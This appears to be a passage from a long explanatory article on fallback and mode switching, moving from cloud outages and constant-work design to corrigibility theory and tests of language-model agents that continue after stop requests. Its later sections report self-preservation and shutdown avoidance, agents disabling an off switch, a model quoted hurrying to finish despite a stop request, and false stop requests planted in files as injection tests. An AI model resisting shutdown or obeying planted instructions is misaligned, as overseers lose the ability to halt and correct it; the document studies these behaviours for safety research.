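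### The case against fallback modes

In the blog post *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, argues that designers should almost never build a fallback. Gabrielson uses "fallback" more narrowly than usual, to mean a different mechanism for achieving the same result. Sending a request to an identical copy of the service is failover, which Gabrielson accepts. According to the post, the argument goes back to a 2006 internal document, "Modes Considered Harmful".

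The main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply-chain database. This database could not keep up with the site's traffic, so each web server stored recent answers in a *cache*. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This fallback worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up, taking down the entire site. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

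The size of the surge depends on the share of requests the cache normally answers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the combined system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

Gabrielson argues from such cases that engineers can't easily test a fallback under the conditions that trigger it, and that a mistake in it may stay hidden for years. The fallback can also fail or make the outage worse. If it were more reliable than the normal mode, the service could use it all the time. Gabrielson therefore prefers to work on making the normal mode more reliable.

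The last objection does not hold for fallbacks that succeed because they do less. Amazon's web servers could have left out the shipping speeds when their caches failed. That would also have been a change of mode, but it would have reduced the load on the database. Their actual fallback was dangerous because it needed more of a scarce resource than the normal mode did.

AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends reduced modes of this kind, such as reading from copies of a database when its main server is unavailable and queuing new entries until that server returns.

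### Doing the same work in good times and bad

A *constant work* system is designed to have no separate emergency mode. *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (MacCárthaigh, 2023) describes how AWS's DNS service uses this design for health checks. Every few seconds, the health checkers send a table of results with a fixed number of entries. A checker with ten targets and room for 10,000 adds 9,990 dummy entries. The DNS servers store each table and consult it whenever they answer a query. If a power cut makes thousands of targets fail at once, the system still does the same amount of work because only the table's contents change.

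AWS also uses constant work to configure some of its network equipment. The equipment loads a complete configuration file every few seconds, even if nothing has changed. If one copy arrives damaged, the next replaces it. A system that sends out only changes has to detect and repair any damage, and it slows down when many changes arrive at once.

The October outage supports this argument, because the load on the health-check system rose when its results began to alternate, and constant work prevents such increases. But a design that regularly copies a full table to every server will also copy any errors in it, so the table needs careful checks before it goes out.

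The main drawback is idle capacity. MacCárthaigh considers the waste negligible for small tables but not for a website that needs 100 web servers at its busiest. If the site needs only 50 for half of each day, running all 100 constantly wastes a quarter of the server time. MacCárthaigh recommends adjusting the number of servers to demand. These adjustments happen every day, so problems with them tend to show up in ordinary operation.

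Providing enough capacity for the worst retry storm costs even more. The service in the worked example would need to handle more than 240 requests a second to be sure of recovering by itself at its normal load of 80, so two thirds of its capacity would normally be idle. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024), by one of the researchers behind the metastability studies, calls staying out of the vulnerable state a naive strategy and, in some cases, an impossible one.

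Limiting retries is much cheaper. If clients may send only one retry for every ten new requests, the load cannot exceed 88 requests a second, and the service recovers with its existing capacity of 100. But more requests fail permanently during a minor fault, when extra retries would have helped.

Constant work doesn't help when demand exceeds capacity. If 150 customers a second send requests to a service that can handle 100, it has to turn some away or let everyone wait, and it needs a rule for choosing. The same applies after a large outage, when urgent work competes with a backlog. A service can avoid many fallback modes, but it probably needs load shedding.

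### Practising for an emergency

If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it constantly in normal operation. A service could run both its main method and the fallback for every request and choose between their answers at random. Engineers would then notice a fault in either one quickly. This works only if both methods give acceptable answers and the service has the capacity to run both at once.

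Otherwise, engineers can hold drills or use *fault injection*, deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. Suppose that hidden faults appear in a fallback once every two years on average, and that every drill finds and fixes them. With one drill a year, the chance that the fallback is broken when an emergency comes is about 21%. With monthly drills it is 2%, and with weekly drills 0.5%. For the spacecraft fallback discussed earlier, a fault chance of about 4% cancelled the whole benefit. Staying below that would require a drill at least every two months.

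Real drills miss some faults. Switching off the cache on one of Amazon's web servers would not have revealed the problem in 2001, because the database could handle the extra load from one server. The engineers would have had to switch off many caches at once under realistic traffic, which could have caused the outage they were trying to prevent. A load test at Twitter caused a metastable failure, but monitoring and a quick response prevented an outage.

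Isaacs and colleagues reduce the risk by first searching for dangerous conditions in models. A simple probabilistic model runs in seconds, so engineers can try thousands of combinations of load, timeout and queue length. They check the most worrying combinations in a detailed simulation, then on real computers running a stand-in for the service, and only then on the service itself. Results sometimes differ between stages. In one comparison, the share of requests that were retries after the surge was 20% higher on the stand-in than in the simulation.

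A drill also needs to include the return to normal. AWS had tested its virtual-server system at large scale but had no prepared procedure for the collapse that followed the DNS repair. AWS promised additional tests of lease recovery. To reproduce the October failure, such a test would have to let a very large number of leases expire, then restore the database while all of them were waiting to be recovered.

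## Learning agents whose objectives or priorities change

A *learning agent* is a program that adjusts its behaviour through experience, usually to earn a higher score, called its *reward*. Unlike a cloud server, which cannot act to avoid a restart, an agent that plans ahead might act to avoid a change of mode if it predicts that the change will lower its reward. Designers may plan such a change, for example by making the agent shut down when someone presses a button. An agent's behaviour can also change in ways nobody planned, as sometimes happens with agents built on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots.

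### The incentive to cause or prevent a switch

Suppose an agent expects a score of 100 if it carries on with its normal plan and 60 if a trigger makes it adopt an emergency plan. If the trigger is certain to fire, the agent gains by giving up anything less than 40 points to prevent it. If the trigger has only a 25% chance of firing, the agent's expected score is 90, so it would give up at most 10 points.

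If the designers raise the emergency plan's score to 130, the agent gains by causing the trigger whenever doing so lowers its score by less than 30. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves both results for a simple model in which an agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed its shutdown button and then acts again. The paper warns that an agent that scores shutdown too highly but can't reach its own button might do something harmful so that its programmers press it.

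An agent penalized for interfering with the button still has an incentive to influence its programmers by any method that falls outside their definition of interference. Soares and colleagues argue that a design that makes an agent search for such methods is already faulty, even if the search is likely to fail.

Scoring both plans at 100 solves the problem only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent finds a way to score 150 in normal mode, it again has a reason to prevent the trigger.

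### Utility indifference

Utility indifference keeps the two scores equal by recalculating the difference between them for every action. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of trouble. The threat is little use if the AI can seize the detonator, so Armstrong looks for a way to make the AI indifferent to being blown up.

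In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the designers add a compensating term to the emergency score:

compensation = expected normal score if the trigger does not fire − expected emergency score if it does

Here the compensation is 100 − 60 = 40, so the agent expects 100 either way and gains nothing by influencing the trigger. Once the trigger has fired, the compensation is fixed and doesn't affect which emergency action scores highest, so the agent still carries out the emergency plan properly.

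Compensation has to be calculated for the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers compensation equal to the value the agent expects once it has reached a place where someone can press the button. An agent compensated this way may still have a reason to avoid that place.

A more serious flaw is that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep the switch working. Suppose disconnecting the switch saves a little effort and so raises the normal score to 101, but would be disastrous in an emergency.

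| Action | Normal score | Emergency score | Compensation | Total in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the switch connected | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Disconnect it | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | 101 |

The agent disconnects the switch because the compensation cancels any loss in an emergency. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that writes software for construction machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. This agent would neglect its fallback because of how its designers score it, whereas Hitomi's operators failed to test theirs by mistake.

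Utility indifference can also reward an agent for causing the switch after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score without a press is 10. The compensation raises the score after tails to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

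Soares and colleagues suggest that a different calculation, based on what would have happened without the press, might fix this second flaw. They consider the lack of maintenance harder to fix, because it follows from the balancing itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can work under certain conditions, but these assume that much of the problem is already solved. They include the human staying vigilant and still being able to shut down any other agents the original one has created.

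### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent that does not plan around its off switch may still learn by trial and error to avoid being shut down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to go out and the person intervened only to protect it.

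Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action temporarily imposed on the agent, rather than as part of its environment. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning algorithm.

Many agents keep a table of values, Q(s, a), each estimating the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Two well-known methods update the table after each step, moving the old value part of the way towards a target:

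Q-learning target = r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose that γ is 1 and only the next step matters. Going outside earns nothing immediately. The best action outside is to carry a box, worth 1, so Q-learning values going outside at 1, even if the person often stops the robot. Sarsa uses what actually happens next. The robot carries a box half the time and is shut down the other half, so Sarsa values going outside at 0.5, and the robot stays in to sort boxes.

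Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change they call Safe Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action the robot's own strategy would have chosen instead of the imposed one. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience is not a reliable substitute, because that is also likely to bias what it learns.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so an interruption cannot be certain to succeed at first, though its chance of success may rise towards 100% as the agent learns. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of environments, but leave open whether it extends to methods that adjust a strategy directly instead of learning a table of values. Developers commonly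 use such methods to train language models.

An agent also should not ignore interruptions that it can predict. A robot that someone switches off at 2 am every night should put down what it is carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong note that this may need a completely different solution, since the robot has to prepare for the interruption without trying to avoid it.

### Newer proposals and their critics

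*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the idea of compensation but changes the comparison. The agent can refuse, without penalty, any request to shut down or change its objective. Its designers reward each action according to how well it would have turned out if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an agent must reach a target and half the time receives a shutdown request on the way. It scores 100 for reaching the target and loses 5 if it makes a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With a bonus of 1, the scores are as follows.

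| Action | Original score | Hudson's score |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse requests | 100 | 100 |
| Go directly and accept them | 50 | 101 |
| Block requests first, refusing any that arrive | 95 | 95 |
| Block requests first, accepting any that arrive | 95 | 96 |

The agent can refuse without penalty, so the detour is pointless, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The scheme also works for the coin toss. The agent would have earned nothing by refusing to shut down after tails, so building the arm leaves its expected score at 5.

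In one design, the agent receives its whole reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its objective from later changes. In Hudson's simulated shutdown task on a small grid, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while the standard alternatives almost never did. In a second task, a large reward for accepting changes worked about as well as this design. Prompting three language models to pursue a goal of this kind greatly reduced their attempts to avoid shutdown.

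Hudson extends the scheme to agents that create other agents, by penalising the creation of any that would resist correction. This addresses the lack of a motive for maintenance, but the designers need a list of the actions that create such agents. The scheme also depends on accurate predictions of what would happen after a refusal, and on blocking requests leaving the agent at least slightly worse off. Even an agent that always accepts shutdown can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

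*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in a broad class of problems. It therefore proposes several rewards in strict order of priority. The agent considers its task only when choosing among actions that are equally good for safety. Hudson's design does not contradict the proof, because the proof covers agents that give some weight to future rewards and Hudson's agent gives them none.

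The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is as natural as these models suggest. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. In the opening example, suppose the agent now thinks that its normal plan may cause a disaster worth −200. With probability *p* of disaster, the plan is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p

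which is less than 60 once *p* exceeds about 13%. The agent would then switch willingly, without any compensation.

This works only if the agent's objective counts the harm that people are worried about. Soares and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and concludes that it should do so with drugs. People's objections would not change its plan, because it judges success by their brain states, not by what they say. Thorstad accepts that the argument requires agents to have some concern for human preferences, but replies that people who predict catastrophe must assume the opposite and rarely defend that assumption.

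Thorstad also criticises a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives. If a short life yields one coin and a long life yields ten, such an agent chooses between them at random and collects 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects ten. The loss can be arbitrarily large. The objection is fair when living longer is a legitimate part of the job, but if the agent can live longer only by resisting shutdown, the design is meant to make it forgo the extra coins.

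### Language models that carry on after a request to stop

Language-model agents rarely have a scoring rule that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to infer their priorities from what they do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models tools and puts them under pressure from scarce resources, time limits and urgent missions. It adds this pressure because well-trained models seldom choose a harmful option in a neutral setting. The benchmark records which tools a model uses, since a model that can state the right answer may still act differently.

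In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether agents stop on request. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed how each of seven models responded. The recordings came from two sets of programming and command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' conversations. They used 50 recordings from each source, six versions of the request and ten insertion points, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

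Most models nearly always stopped. Overall, the seven models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests based on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% of those based on developers' conversations and 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while four stayed at or below 1.1% in all three settings.

Failures were much more common in an earlier round without the signature check, and their frequency varied greatly with the wording of the request. Models told that they had used 95% of their token budget (the amount of text they were allowed to process) and must stop immediately failed to stop in 20.6% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2. When models were told that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, the rates were 0.9% and 3.1%. In the main tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 responded to the budget warning by writing,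 "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

This suggests that a shortage can make an agent hurry to finish instead of stopping. But the two requests also differ in that only one cites a person's authority. With the signature check available, the budget warning still had the highest rate on SWE-bench Verified, at 1.5%, but not in the other two settings.

Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files and database results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. An agent makes a false switch if it stops for one of these, and a missed switch if it ignores a genuine request. The table compares false and missed switches without the signature check.

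| Model | Missed switches | False switches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that readily obeyed genuine requests tended to obey false ones too. The comparison is rough because the false requests all used the overseer's wording, while the genuine ones used all six wordings. With only 32 false requests per model, small differences mean little. Still, a model that stops for every request or for none has a poor trigger, because it doesn't separate genuine requests from false ones. Making such a model more or less cautious only trades one kind of error for the other.

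With the signature check, missed switches on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 23.0% to zero for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen, but rose from 6.7% to 8.5% for DeepSeek. Qwen often called genuine requests suspicious without using the check.

Agents can also fail to switch objectives when their tools stop working. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) finds that agents treat every tool failure as temporary and retry with small variations, without working out whether the fault will last. One agent noted that all three of its tools had denied it access and that it "Could stop", but it carried on. Cloud clients also retry when they should give up, but they are following a fixed rule, whereas this agent had written down the option of stopping.

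### Several goals that collapse into one

In some tests, a model balances several goals at first and then pursues only one. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which language models managed two or more simulated resources over many steps. In some versions, every resource had a target level, and too much was as bad as too little. In others, more of each resource was always better but with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep the resources in balance.

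Models sometimes managed this for a while, then started increasing one resource continually and neglecting the others, even as their rewards became negative. Pihlakas reports that they occasionally recovered.

Pihlakas's post is a plan for further research and gives no failure rates. Pihlakas guesses that stress, boredom or a sense of failure makes the change more likely. The post also suggests that a model imitates its own recent actions, so a record of raising the same resource several times in a row makes the model more likely to raise it again. Pihlakas notes that a shorter record might therefore improve performance, even though it gives the model less information. In these tasks, the current resource levels are enough to choose the best action.

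### A changed objective or only changed behaviour

Two tests could distinguish a model that has come to value food above everything else from one that is merely repeating itself. Suppose the model keeps choosing action A, which raises the food supply, long after there is enough food. If the experimenters swap the labels so that action B now raises food, the model should switch to B if it values food most and keep choosing A if it is repeating itself. If clearing its record of past actions restores the balance, repetition is the better explanation. Pihlakas proposes varying the length of the record and resetting it after a failure.

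The evidence about shutdown requests points mostly to changed behaviour. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

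A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when they learned that the purpose was to delete them and install a more capable system. Models trying to preserve themselves should have resisted more after that explanation. Most of their original resistance therefore looks like an attempt to finish the assigned task under unclear instructions.

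Unclear instructions do not explain every failure to stop. In the developers' conversations tested by Biyani and colleagues, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been mistakes in choosing the command. Among the failures in these conversations that were labelled with a reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing in 18.5%, and said that the task came first in another 25.8%.

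Even that does not establish what the agent was pursuing, because a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its action. Biyani and colleagues make the same point about their own labels, and in 52.1% of the failures on SWE-bench Verified the agent gave no reason. An agent that puts its task first may also have ranked finishing the task above stopping from the beginning, in which case the request revealed that ranking and did not change the agent's objective. To show a change, researchers would need to measure the same agent's priorities before and after the pressure, in several tasks, and find that the new priorities persist.

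### Giving agents explicit operating modes

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose initial safety constraints weaken over a long task. It attributes such problems partly to the lack of an explicit record of the agent's state, since the agent generates its next step from the text so far. Ordinary software around the model can keep that record and enforce an operating mode, much as a safety monitor overrides a learned controller.

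*JW-ASTClaw* (2026), a system of agents for running a solar telescope, has four levels. At the first, a remote language model analyses the data and gives advice. If the network fails, the system drops to the second level, where the agents only summarise data and the design calls for a smaller local model to make the decisions. The third level is a program with fixed rules, and the fourth is a human observer. The system leaves the first level after three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second limit, and returns after a single success.

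This rule works well when the network connection fails completely but less well when it is unreliable. If the system makes one call a minute and half of them fail at random, it takes 14 minutes on average to get three failures in a row, and another two to get a success. The system would leave the top level about 90 times a day. Requiring three successes in a row before returning would reduce this to about 51, but the system would then spend half its time below the top level instead of an eighth. The simple rule is probably good enough here, because switching doesn't require a restart and separate safety checks apply to every command.

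People also need to know which mode an agent is in. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes defined "degraded profiles", such as fixed local rules when remote models are unavailable or human review when confidence drops. The system records the current profile so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation, as a pilot might after an aircraft's control law changes. The right profile depends on the job, since a customer-support agent can give a limited answer but a safety-critical controller may have to halt.

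Modes are harder to manage when many agents react to each other. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a surge of genuine visitors for an attack and blocks them. A second agent detects less traffic and shuts down some servers. When the first agent lets the visitors back in, too few servers remain to handle them.

Goujon's remedy is hysteresis. An agent may reverse a decision only if the reversal improves its objective by at least a set percentage. To choose the percentage, Goujon borrows Hespanha and Morse's formula for average dwell time. With eight possible modes, a 10% threshold and old evidence fading at 0.0005 per second, the result is

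ln(1.10)/(2 × 0.0005 × 8) ≈ 12 seconds

Goujon acknowledges that no one has shown that the theorem's assumptions, such as that the machine is linear, hold for an agent. Even if a team of language models met them, the formula would give only the dwell time that the rule produces. Goujon says engineers must estimate the dwell time required for stability case by case.

The connection is loose, as the suggested starting values show. For finance, Goujon proposes a dwell time of 30 seconds to five minutes. With the other numbers unchanged, five minutes would require a threshold of about 1,000%, so an agent could reverse a decision only if the alternative were 11 times as good. Goujon notes that the other numbers would also have to differ between industries.

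Slow reactions can undermine hysteresis as well. In Goujon's simple model of delay, the agents' corrections settle down only if

strength of correction × delay < π/2

If the agents correct a disagreement at a rate of 10% per second, the swings will grow if the delay exceeds about 16 seconds, as it would with a language model that needs 20 seconds to respond. This too is a rough analogy, and Goujon reports no measurements. Engineers could use 12 seconds as a first setting for trials, but they have no basis for treating it as a safety limit.

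Other parts of the design are useful without the theorem. If the service that authorises actions fails, agents may continue only with low- or moderate-risk actions that it approved in advance, within fixed limits and for a short time. High-risk actions must wait until the service returns, and irreversible ones always need a person's approval. Policy changes that restrict the agents take effect at once, while changes that give them more freedom are subject to the dwell time.

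Explicit modes generally change what an agent may do without changing its objective. If the agent keeps learning during use, the restrictions may lower its reward, and it could learn to avoid the situations that trigger them, as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors. To prevent this, its developers would need an update rule like Safe Sarsa's, which does not penalize an action for the restriction that follows it.
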